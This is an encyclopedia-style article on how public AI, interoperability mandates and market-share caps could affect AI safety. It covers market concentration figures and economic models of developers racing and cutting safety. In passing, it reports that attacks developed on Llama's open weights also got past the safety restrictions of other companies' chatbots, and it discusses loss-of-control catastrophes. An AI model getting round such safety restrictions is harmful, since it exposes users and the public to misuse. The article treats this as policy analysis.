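# Public and interoperable AI infrastructure and its effect on AI safety

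## What public AI, interoperability mandates and concentration caps are

Public AI, interoperability mandates and concentration caps are three ways a government can change who supplies artificial intelligence and on what terms. *Public AI* means AI models, computing power or data services that a public body funds, provides and governs. An *interoperability mandate* is a legal duty on a company to let rivals' products work with its own. A *concentration cap* limits the share of a market, or of a key input such as computing power, that one company may hold. Supporters of these measures mostly talk about prices, access and the political power of large technology companies. The measures would also affect safety, though not obviously for the better, because they change how many organisations build AI, how far those organisations depend on one another, and how much governments know about their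 work.

### Where the measures apply

Between a chip factory and a person typing a question to a chatbot lies a chain of suppliers. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, divide it into four layers: hardware (chips and the machines that print them), cloud computing (the data centres on which companies train and run models), the models with their data, and the applications that people use, such as ChatGPT. Agents, meaning programs that take actions for a user and do not only answer questions, belong with the applications. Each measure could apply at several points on the chain:

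| | Chips and cloud computing | Models | Applications and agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI | A state-backed computing centre for university researchers | A language model that a public agency runs for anyone to use | A tutoring service that a school authority runs |
| Interoperability mandate | A duty to let customers move their work to a rival's cloud | A duty to accept requests in a common format, so that software written for one model runs on another | A duty to let a rival's agent place an order or read a calendar for its user |
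| Concentration cap | A ceiling on one company's share of AI computing power | A ceiling on one company's share of model usage | A ceiling on one assistant's share of users |

New York State already pays for a computing centre, Empire AI, at the university in Buffalo, and leaves the technical decisions largely to scientists at partner universities.

Public AI is the hardest of the three to define, because its supporters disagree on what it includes. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, define it as publicly accessible models that public bodies fund, provide and govern. Sitaraman and Parek count government efforts to build any of the four layers, but exclude regulation and open-source projects without government backing. Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, in *Policy 101*, a primer from Harvard's Ash Center, also include utility-style regulation of private AI companies.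 The difference matters for safety because, if regulation counts as public AI, the claim that public AI improves oversight is close to true by definition. The narrower sense is therefore more useful.

Even in the narrower sense, the arrangements vary a good deal. A *public option* is an optional service that a public body provides alongside private ones. Other governments buy AI services from private firms, fund networks of universities, or act through companies in which the state has large holdings. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power, datasets and tools, relied mainly on donations when Sitaraman and Parek described it. Its donors included Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Anthropic.

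Interoperability mandates are familiar from telephone networks, where linking separate networks so that their users can reach each other is usually called *interconnection*. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, doubt that such rules can be applied to AI unchanged. An interoperability rule can open an online marketplace's connections between buyers and sellers to competitors, but a foundation model (a large model that others adapt to many uses) mostly automates tasks and may have no network of users to open. However, they add that companies are building models into existing platforms, and that regulators urgently need to adapt some of the platform rules. Agents seem to be the strongest case for interoperability mandates, since an agent that can't work with other companies' services is not much use.

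A concentration cap works against the economics of the industry. Training a leading model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little, so the average cost falls with each customer added. Vipra and Korinek conclude that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one producer can serve more cheaply than several. A cap in such a market forces the leader to turn customers away, and another producer must repeat much of the training expense to serve them.

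### What safety covers

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include ordinary unreliability and loss of control, in which a system acts in ways its operators cannot correct or stop. The systemic risks concern jobs and human autonomy, which the three measures affect less directly.

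A definition of safety for judging these measures needs to cover accidents and loss of control, misuse, and the loss of a service that people depend on. Vipra and Korinek point out that a model's provider can cut off any customer, which could be catastrophic for businesses built on the model. Vincent and colleagues give the example of a medical text-processing industry that comes to rely on a single model and then suffers when the operator changes its policies.

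Reducing one of these harms can increase another. A hospital that signs up a second AI supplier protects itself against an outage, but it also gives one more company access to its records.

### Competition, redundancy and oversight capacity

The measures could affect safety through competition between developers. Schneier, a security technologist, argues in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* that a public option would set a baseline of price, quality and ethical practice that companies would have to match or exceed. This is plausible because, as Vipra and Korinek note, a company has little reason to spend money on quality when its customers cannot leave, and a rival gives them an alternative. Vipra and Korinek also warn that concentration may bring dangerous capabilities sooner, because a few companies with monopoly profits can buy more chips and hire more researchers than many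 small ones could.

The opposite worry is a *race to the bottom*, in which rivals each cut safety for speed until all are less safe than any of them wanted. Their motive is *first-mover advantage*, the gain in market share or profit from releasing a product before rivals. Vipra and Korinek accept that one responsible developer would be preferable to breakneck competition, because society would have time to understand and regulate the technology. They also see a possible benefit in monopolists selling less at a higher price, since less use may be better if each use of a model carries risks for outsiders.

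The effect of competition on AI safety depends largely on whether caution wins customers. It should when buyers can observe it and would be harmed without it. A bank choosing a model for its own accounts will care whether the model leaks data. But no subscriber loses money because a stranger used the same model to plan a cyberattack. This suggests that competition is more likely to improve reliability than to prevent misuse, a conjecture that bears on economists' formal models of the AI race. Public developers face competitive pressure too. Vincent and colleagues say that public AI risks irrelevance unless it is good, or at least competitive with private services.

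*Redundancy* means having a second system able to take over when the first fails. If two suppliers are each out of service 1 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both are out together 0.01 percent of the time. If half of each supplier's downtime comes from a cause they share, both are out together about 0.5 percent of the time, or fifty times as often. Engineers call the failure of several systems at once from a shared flaw or dependency *common-cause failure*.

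AI models from four different companies have been found to share a weakness. Meta released its Llama model as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run its trained parameters and nobody can recall them. Vipra and Korinek report that programmers used those parameters to devise attacks that also got past the safety restrictions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

Adding suppliers can make the service more dependable but misuse more likely. An outage harms a well-prepared customer only if every supplier goes down, while a criminal looking for help needs only one supplier to let a dangerous request through. If ten suppliers each have a 1 percent chance of allowing such a request, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 9.6 percent. An interoperability mandate similarly makes the second supplier usable at short notice but creates a connection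 along which an attack or a faulty instruction can travel.

*Oversight capacity* is the skill, access, computing power and legal authority that let a public body inspect AI and act on what it finds. Vincent and colleagues argue that building and running AI gives public institutions practical experience that regulating from outside cannot replace, even under rules as strict as those for public utilities. A public model would also let researchers study the internal workings of a large system, which private companies often do not allow. Vincent and colleagues concede that full transparency can conflict with safety, and that a service open to everyone still needs some way to limit dangerous uses.

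A state that builds AI may also develop its own stake in it. A ministry that has spent heavily on a model has a reason to play down the model's failures, and a treasury that owns shares in an AI company has a reason to treat it leniently. Sitaraman and Parek warn that a government that contracts the work out may lose the capacity to understand the technology and act independently of its contractors. The donations to the American research pilot illustrate the problem, since companies that a government might need to inspect were supplying its researchers' tools.

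Some AI safety researchers hold that a small number of developers is easier to monitor. Vipra and Korinek report that view but weigh it against the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A few very large companies have more money for lobbying and more to gain from it.

### The market in 2026

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. The calculation is to take each company's market share in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

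HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. The U.S. Department of Justice's explanatory note *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which produce an index of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. The maximum is 10,000, when one firm has the whole market. American agencies generally treat a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same figure, so an index of 2,500 corresponds to four equal firms.

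For AI, measured concentration depends heavily on what one counts. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a marketing agency's tally of Similarweb's web-traffic estimates, gives ChatGPT 56.6 percent of visits to the seven largest chatbot websites in October 2026, Google's Gemini 24.7 percent and Anthropic's Claude 11.7 percent. Squaring and adding all seven shares gives about 3,970. The tally omits assistants inside other apps, such as Meta AI, and major Chinese chatbots such as Doubao, so the figure for all chatbots is probably lower. For phone apps, Fortune (2026) reported early-2026 estimates of 45.3 percent for ChatGPT, 25.2 percent for Gemini and 15.2 percent for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

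Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gets a very different result using usage data from OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many companies' models. No provider there had as much as a fifth of usage in July 2026, and the index was about 1,150. In cloud computing, Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports that the three largest companies had 61 percent of worldwide spending in the third quarter of 2026, with Amazon at 26 percent, Microsoft at 19 percent and Google at 16 percent.

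| Market | Largest shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot web visits, October 2026 (Momentic) | 56.6%, 24.7%, 11.7% | about 3,970 |
| Chatbot phone apps, early 2026 (Fortune) | 45.3%, 25.2%, 15.2% | at least 2,900 |
| Model usage on OpenRouter, July 2026 (Akimitsu) | 19% for the largest | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing, third quarter of 2026 (Haranas) | 26%, 19%, 16% | about 1,350 |
| AI chips, 2025 (Akimitsu) | 86% for the largest | at least 7,400 |
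| Advanced chip packaging, 2025 (Akimitsu) | 90% for the largest | 8,100 |

The chatbot and OpenRouter figures differ because people who send requests through a routing platform have already chosen a tool that makes switching easy, and most chatbot users have not. Neither group represents all AI use. The choice of measure matters to lawmakers because a 30 percent cap would bind OpenAI if the law counted web visits, but would bind no company if it counted OpenRouter usage or spending on cloud computing.

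Chatbot use has become less concentrated. The concentration index calculated from Momentic's shares was about 5,580 in October 2025, down more than a quarter in a year, while ChatGPT's visits fell by only 2 percent. Gemini gained the most, which Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) attributes to Google's existing distribution through its search engine, Android and office software. The index fell as Google, the third-largest cloud company, expanded into another layer of the chain.

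Concentration is far more severe further up the supply chain, in chipmaking. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins memory and logic into an AI chip, and another, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Three competing clouds that depend on the same factory therefore provide less redundancy than they appear to. Akimitsu argues that antitrust law cannot reach these layers because they are in foreign or state hands. This holds for packaging and printing machines, but not for AI chips themselves, because the dominant designer, Nvidia, is American.

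### Advocates and opponents

Public AI has the best-organised supporters. Schneier wants a public option "not to replace corporate AI but to serve as a counterbalance", and compares it to public roads and the postal service. According to Sitaraman and Parek, proponents argue that public projects can serve needs that profit-seeking companies neglect, put competitive pressure on an already consolidated industry, and reduce dependence on foreign technology companies. Safety is not prominent among these arguments. Vincent and colleagues come closer to a safety argument when they say that public AI complements regulation by building the expertise regulators need.

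In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the free-market R Street Institute, Adam Thierer opposes government ownership or control of AI. He argues that markets are a process of discovery, and that state control would let officials decide which firms deserve support and which technical solutions get built. He objects in particular to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50 percent public stake in large AI companies and to reported talks between Trump administration officials and AI companies about shares or profit-sharing. He prefers broad taxes or generally applicable rules. Some of these objections don't apply to a public option, which leaves private companies in private hands, but officials would still have to choose which technical approach to fund.

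The distinctions are less clear for interoperability. Vipra and Korinek include it among the quality standards that regulators should enforce on the most advanced producers, alongside safety, privacy and reliability, but they also caution against copying platform rules. Vincent and colleagues favour standard technical components maintained by publicly accountable bodies because these would make the businesses that build on AI more stable. Neither group treats interoperability between rivals as a safety measure in its own right.

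Fixed caps on market share have the weakest support among these writers, including those who fear concentration most. Vipra and Korinek say that regulators should keep the market contestable, meaning open to newcomers, rather than determine the number of companies. They would scrutinise mergers, exclusive deals and pricing first, and turn to break-ups only if other measures fail. Researchers who want few developers because few are easier to monitor have a reason to oppose caps altogether. Akimitsu thinks the debate focuses on the wrong layers, and expects export controls and industrial policy to do what antitrust cannot.

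### Three questions for historical comparisons

People on every side of this debate draw analogies to older systems. Schneier cites roads and the postal service; Vincent and colleagues mention public banking, national health services, libraries and the physics laboratory CERN; Vipra and Korinek cite public utilities; and Thierer cites the history of state control over communications. Payment systems, telephone networks and public identity systems offer a longer record than AI does of what happens when governments build a service, open it to competitors or limit its largest provider. Three questions help decide how much of that record applies to AI.

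A payment is simpler to check than a message to an AI agent. It consists of an amount, a sender and a recipient, and a computer can check each against fixed rules. A message to an agent can contain any instruction expressible in ordinary language, and no fixed rule will separate all the harmful ones from the rest.

Some harmful exchanges can be reversed, but others can't. A bank can sometimes return money that a customer sent by mistake, but nobody can take back an open-weight model after strangers have downloaded it, or make someone forget how to carry out an attack.

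A flaw in a widely used model may produce slightly wrong advice in thousands of offices for months before anyone connects the cases, whereas both callers notice at once when a telephone line goes dead.

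## Economic models of competition, public entry and safety

Economists have studied the worry about a race to the bottom using small mathematical models in which a few developers choose how fast to go and how careful to be. The economists choose the inputs, so the resulting disaster probabilities aren't forecasts. The models are more useful for finding out which conditions make competition dangerous, and whether a public developer or an interoperability mandate would change those conditions. They cover only competition, so they leave out things like a hospital's need for a second supplier or what an inspector learns from running a model.

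### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. It became a journal article in 2016, and economists still build on it. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

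Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all teams take the same precautions. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, compared with losing to a rival, is worth s × e. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, and the team wins one time in n. The gain, ε × s × e/μ, equals the loss, ε/n, when

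s = μ / (e × n)

and teams take complete precautions if the formula gives 1 or more. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams settle at a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams settle at 0.2, and the chance is 80 percent. More teams lower safety because each team pays for its own carelessness only when it wins. With five teams that happens one time in five, while the advantage from cutting a corner is as large as before.

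In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a team's expected payoff is the expected level of safety multiplied by a number that depends only on n and e. Every team would therefore gain if all of them took complete precautions, but a team that did so alone would lose the race to another team.

The maximum capability μ determines how much a team gains by cutting safety. When μ is large, teams differ widely in skill and a small cut in safety rarely changes who wins. The value of μ also affects whether adding teams raises or lowers the risk. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only the weaker teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 6, the model's formulas give a disaster probability of about 2.1 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five. With μ at 1, the probability rises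 from 56 to 72 percent as the number of teams goes from two to five. An extra developer is thus most dangerous where a small cut in safety produces a large lead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) similarly concludes that races between states for a dangerous military technology are usually riskier when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

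### What another developer adds

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race between AI developers in calendar time. It covers a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, with safety research held at 5 percent. A developer that devotes more computing power to capability research finishes sooner, but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any developer ruins them all. If none occurs, one developer wins a commercial prize worth Π, and every developer keeps a further value B whether it wins or not. The parameter κ sets the strength of first-mover advantage. At Gan's value of 0.075 a month, a year's head start multiplies a developer's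 odds against a rival by about 2.5.

Whether a developer slows down depends on what a month of delay is worth to it. *Hazard* is the rate at which a catastrophe may strike in a given month. Adding it up over the takeoff period gives a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). Gan calls the reduction in H from one more month of delay the value of a month. A racing developer accepts a further month of delay only if that value reaches the *racing hurdle*:

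hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)Π / (Π + NB)

Here N is the number of developers and r is the rate at which they discount later profits, 0.25 percent a month. The formula weighs the costs of delay to a single developer against the benefit. Arriving later costs the developer r. It also lowers the developer's odds of winning the prize, which costs κ(N − 1)/N multiplied by the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB). In return, delay reduces only the hazard from the developer's own research, which is one Nth of the industry's total. The benefit must therefore be N times as large to make delay worthwhile, so the hurdle is N times the sum of the two costs.

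Gan sets the prize at three times B. For two developers, discounting contributes 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 percent a month and the contest contributes 7.5 × 3/5 = 4.5 percent, which makes 5.0. The same sum for larger numbers gives:

| Developers | Discounting, Nr (% a month) | Contest (% a month) | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
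|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Research rises much faster than the hurdle because the value of a month rises slowly as developers speed up. That value is 5.0 percent when they use 11 percent of their computing power for research and 8.3 percent when they use half. With four developers, research reaches its limit of 95 percent of computing power, since the remaining 5 percent goes to safety. Most of the hurdle comes from the contest for the prize. If all three developers had to follow one common speed, chosen to maximise their joint profits, none could gain on the others and the hurdle would be just r. They would then use 0.06 percent of their computing power for research and take 69 months, with a 6 percent probability of catastrophe.

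Gan describes the calibration as illustrative. The 75 percent figure comes from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three developers would spend half their computing power on research. The three-developer row is therefore an assumption, and only the other rows are results. Gan also reports a case in which racing at full speed carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe. A common rule would then lower the probability to 3.8 percent, and the contest accounts for less of the gap. Surveys of AI researchers put the median probability of catastrophe lower still, at 5 to 10 percent. Gan's method stops working below about 11.8 percent, because discounting and the sharing of hazard would then lead developers to spend more than the assumed half of their computing power on research even without a contest.

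The table also assumes that the industry's hazard at a given speed is the same however many developers there are, and this assumption matters more for a concentration cap. It means a fourth developer adds danger only by making the others hurry. If each developer instead brings its own hazard, Gan's formula gives hurdles of about 7.5 percent for two developers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Existing developers would have no reason to speed up when a fourth arrived, and might slow a little. The total probability of catastrophe still rises with each added developer in every case Gan calculates, up to five, because there are more places where something can go wrong. A cap that turned three leading developers into four would therefore raise the risk under either assumption.

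### Cutting the reward for arriving first

Changing the reward for being first has a larger effect than changing the number of developers by one. When Gan halves κ, so that a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds by about 1.6, three developers cut research from 50 to 8 percent of their computing power. The takeoff period lengthens from 18 to 29 months and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. Halving the prize's share of the industry's value also lowers the probability to 49 percent.

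An interoperability mandate could be read as a cut in κ. This is an inference, since Gan models no such mandate, but the paper describes a moderate κ as a market in which customers can switch to a later model, and a mandate is meant to make switching easier. The mandate would probably also help more developers survive, which has the opposite effect on Gan's hurdle. As a rough comparison, Gan's formula implies that a fourth developer leaves the hurdle unchanged if κ falls by about 25 percent, and a fifth if κ falls by about 38 percent. If each developer brings its own hazard, halving κ while adding a fourth developer still lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to less than 60. On these numbers, a fairly small reduction in first-mover advantage would offset the effect of an extra competitor.

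An interoperability mandate would reduce only part of a leading developer's advantage. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, trace that advantage to several sources. Customers face switching costs, for example when an assistant has learned their habits. A popular product collects data that improves it further. A developer with the best internal model can also use it to build the next one faster. Rules on connecting products and moving data would lower switching costs and might spread some of the data. They would not affect a developer's private use of its own best model, and that advantage seems likely to grow as AI takes over more of the research.

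Complete sharing would go much further. Gan considers a version of open source in which every developer publishes its capability findings at once, so all work from a shared frontier. No developer can then get ahead, and the contest disappears. Because each developer's research also speeds up everyone's progress and raises the hazard everyone faces, each developer has reason to weigh that hazard in full. The hurdle falls to r, and the developers slow to the same pace as under a common rule.

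Real sharing falls short of this in ways that Gan acknowledges. A developer that publishes after six months keeps a six-month lead, and research that it never publishes brings back a private reason to hurry. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out. The model also omits misuse. Its catastrophe is a failure or loss of control of the AI itself, but people who want to misuse a powerful system can read published findings too. An open-weight release differs from publishing findings because it lets people run a finished model while its developer may keep the methods secret. It could therefore increase misuse without doing much to end the race.

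### A cautious public developer

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while competing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Gan gives every new developer its own full supply of computing power, but their model divides a fixed industry total among more firms, which is closer to what a concentration cap on computing power would do. In this model, adding firms still increases the share of total resources spent on speed and the chance that AGI brings disaster.

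They also find a critical market size below which a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, the race is so dangerous that achieving AGI has negative value to a firm, but firms still race. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

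Suppose a hypothetical company values its own safe success at 100, a rival's safe success at 0 and a catastrophe at −100, and any private winner has a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Winning is then worth −20 on average, so the company would prefer that nobody built the system. But losing to a private rival is worth −60, which is 40 points worse than winning, so the company races.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that cautious public entry can improve welfare in some environments, and UChicago Harris adds that a government project designed for safety could encourage private competitors to be more careful. The reason seems to be that a company gains less from winning when it might otherwise lose to a safer public developer. In the example, if a public system had only a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, losing to it would be worth −10 to the company, which is better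 than winning. If the public developer won one in five of the races the company lost, the company's advantage from winning would shrink from 40 points to 30. If it won four in five, the advantage would disappear.

The public developer therefore has to be both careful and quite likely to win, but care takes time, which makes winning less likely. In Gan's model, a developer that kept to the coordinated pace would arrive 51 months after rivals that race. Its odds of beating any one of them would be about 1 in 46, so they would have little reason to respond to it. A government could avoid this problem only by giving the public developer far more computing power than a private company has, so that it could be careful without falling behind.

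Gan also calculates what happens when one of three existing developers slows to the coordinated pace. The other two cut research from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement from a rule that binds all three. This may overstate what a new public developer would achieve. An existing developer that slows down largely drops out of the contest, leaving its rivals with one less competitor, but if a new public developer entered slowly, the existing developers would still face all their current competitors.

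In Gan's model, a public developer that races adds as much risk as a private one. A fourth developer raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 81 percent, regardless of who owns it. One reason to expect a public developer to race is the risk of irrelevance that Vincent and colleagues describe. Another is that governments want national champions. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a state that hated losing to a foreign rival would have high enmity and take more risk. A law could commit a public developer to caution more firmly than a company's promise could, but a later government could repeal the law.

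A public option could also slow the race without winning it. If it served ordinary users with a good model some way behind the frontier, it would take revenue from whoever wins. In Gan's terms, this lowers the prize, and a smaller prize slows everyone. The effect depends on how much of the expected prize comes from services that a slightly older model can provide. If investors are paying for the chance to own the first AI that surpasses human scientists, a cheap public chatbot won't deter them.

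Governments could also pay for safety research and publish it. Gan finds that making safety research a quarter more productive would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept racing at the same speed. But they respond by racing faster, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. Across the cases Gan tests, the extra speed offsets between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. Requiring every developer to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety lowers the probability to about 54 percent, though developers again race faster. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which audits safety but does not limit speed, will not slow the race. These results favor public safety research because it is useful even when nobody cooperates.

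Giving private firms public computing power is riskier. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that increasing each firm's resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, firms in a market with few competitors may use extra resources to improve safety alongside capability. In a crowded market, the same subsidy makes disaster more likely. A concentration cap on computing power could therefore do harm in a market with few firms, because it would reduce each firm's resources and increase the number of firms.

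### Releasing too early, or not at all

Choi and colleagues model a company's choice between releasing a system now and testing it first, whereas the models so far treat the whole race as one contest. Their model has two companies and two periods. A company that releases in the first period learns for certain whether its system is safe, and withdraws it if it isn't. A company that waits can run *beta testing*, private trials that catch some unsafe systems but not necessarily all. If one company releases first and both systems turn out safe, that company keeps more than half of the market.

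This leads to premature release, as in the following example. Suppose a safe system earns a profit of 1 per period, each system has a one in four chance of being unsafe, a company whose system fails pays 4 in liability, and testing catches every fault. Releasing immediately has an expected payoff of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25 in the first period. Testing would reveal just as much about whether the system is safe, so two companies acting together would both wait.

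Now suppose a company that releases first keeps 70 percent of the market. If one company releases early, a rival that follows at once shares the market and the liability, so its expected loss is 0.125. In return, the rival has 50 percent of the market in the second period instead of 30 percent, which matters only if both systems are safe. If their faults are independent, both are safe with a probability of about 0.56. The expected benefit is then 0.11, less than the loss, so the rival waits. If the companies build on the same technology, so that both systems are safe or neither is, the probability rises to 0.75 and the benefit to 0.15, so the rival releases early too. Each company's expected payoff over the two periods is then 0.25, compared with 0.375 if both had waited.

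In the same case, neither company would want to release first if it expected the other to hold back, since a company that releases alone loses the full 0.25. But believing that the other is about to release is enough to start what Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

Similar technology raises the risk of common-cause failure, and in this economic model it also makes companies more impatient. The same attacks worked on Llama and on three other companies' chatbots, which suggests that their technology is already considerably similar. An interoperability mandate could increase the similarity if it led companies to share models or training methods, but a common format for requests between programs wouldn't necessarily make the models more alike.

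The opposite problem arises when private testing is poor. Suppose the two systems are certain to share any fault, beta testing reveals nothing, and the chance of a fault is 30 percent. Releasing at once loses 0.5 in the first period and brings in 0.7 in the second, since the system is safe 70 percent of the time, so the companies would together gain 0.2. But if the company that releases first keeps only 60 percent of the later market, it brings in 0.42, which is less than the 0.5 it loses. Each company would rather wait and learn from its rival's release, so neither releases. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, caused by free-riding on the other company's experiment.

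A mandate that weakens first-mover advantage would make this problem worse. With a 75 percent share, the early company in this example gains only 0.025 but would still go ahead, while with 60 percent it would stay out. So a mandate that reduces the pressure to race can also leave no company willing to find out how a system behaves in use.

This is a reasonable argument for a public developer, which doesn't need to recover the cost of an experiment from customers. It could run a limited release and publish the results, and private companies with similar systems would learn from them. The argument depends on being able to withdraw the system, as Choi and colleagues assume. A public body couldn't withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it. Choi and colleagues also define too little entry as less than would maximize the companies' joint profits. They find that when a catastrophe would do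 great harm to society, it is usually best if nobody releases early, so too little entry by this definition is then no loss to the public.

Reducing the number of companies to one would not by itself prevent early release. For example, a monopolist that faces liability of 4 and whose testing catches 80 percent of faults releases at once if the chance of a fault is below about 24 percent. If a catastrophe would cause total harm of 40, and consumers gain as much from a safe system as the company does, immediate release is in the public interest only if that chance is below about 6 percent. Choi and colleagues show that liability makes the two thresholds equal when it is set at the total harm divided by one plus the ratio of consumers' gains to the company's profit, which is 20 in this case. They recommend aligning the companies' joint interests through liability, then reducing first-mover advantage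 and the similarity of systems, with direct regulation where those measures aren't enough.

### Competition over everyday errors

Competition threatens safety in all of these models. Tsoy (2026) reaches a more favourable result in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* by considering a different kind of harm. One supplier provides a language model to several competing companies. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose customer service chatbot sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency, not the supplier, then loses its reputation or pays a fine. The supplier and the agencies can both pay for more safety training, but the agencies' own data suits their needs better than the supplier's does.

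In Tsoy's model, agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, which lets it take customers from other agencies. Most of this gain is a transfer from those agencies. The incentive to overspend is stronger when the agencies sell similar services and when there are more of them. If doubling the safety data halves the number of accidents and the agencies' services are close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), two agencies each choose a level of safety about 1.3 times what the industry would choose jointly. With five agencies, the figure is about 1.9.

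More competition doesn't always increase total safety, though. With five agencies instead of two, profits are smaller and each agency has less business over which to spread the cost of training. With the same numbers, each of the five chooses a level of safety about a fifth lower than each of the two would, not counting anything the supplier does. That choice still compares better with the industry's preferred level, because the preferred level falls even faster.

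The supplier's safety training benefits all the agencies, so it can be the cheapest way to improve safety, but the agencies pay for it only through fees that each negotiates separately. The supplier therefore receives only part of the value it creates and may invest too little. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay more, but separate bargaining gives them no way to do so. Tsoy finds that the supplier invests more when it charges subscriptions than when it charges by usage, because usage fees discourage the agencies from using the model. A minimum safety standard also raises investment, although a very strict one may cause agencies to give up the model or the supplier to leave the market.

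Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Still, the result supports the earlier conjecture that competition does more to improve reliability than to prevent misuse, since the travel agency cares about bad advice only because it costs the agency money. The argument for a mandate is therefore strongest for companies that use models, where easier switching lets a dissatisfied agency leave its supplier. Easier switching might also push suppliers to spend more on safety, but Tsoy's main model has only one supplier, so it can't test this.

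### When rivals hold back

In most race models, developers choose a speed once, but real companies watch each other for years. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a maximum speed of 1. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a speed g below 1. There is no danger while the most capable system stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

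What the firms do depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of the threshold. The model combines the danger along a race into a single figure, the effective hazard:

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two values | Racing or restraint, depending on what each expects |
| Above (1 − g)α | Restraint only |

Both limits come from comparing the hazard with the profit growth that racing adds. If both firms race, their profits grow faster than under restraint by (1 − g)(α − β). The firms jointly prefer to race when the hazard is below this amount, and both do better by holding back when it is above. But a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses (1 − g)α of growth, because it falls behind without stopping the other, so it slows down alone only when the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

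With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.0. Fudenberg and Koh work through a hazard of 0.9, where both outcomes are possible. Suppose a firm starts slightly ahead of a rival that never stops racing. If it slows to the speed of the safety threshold until the rival catches up and then races again, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. This small difference is enough to keep the race going. If the firm expected its rival to hold back after catching up, it would slow down. A firm that has fallen behind races in either outcome. Players in the laboratory race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also chose unsafe development more often when they were behind.

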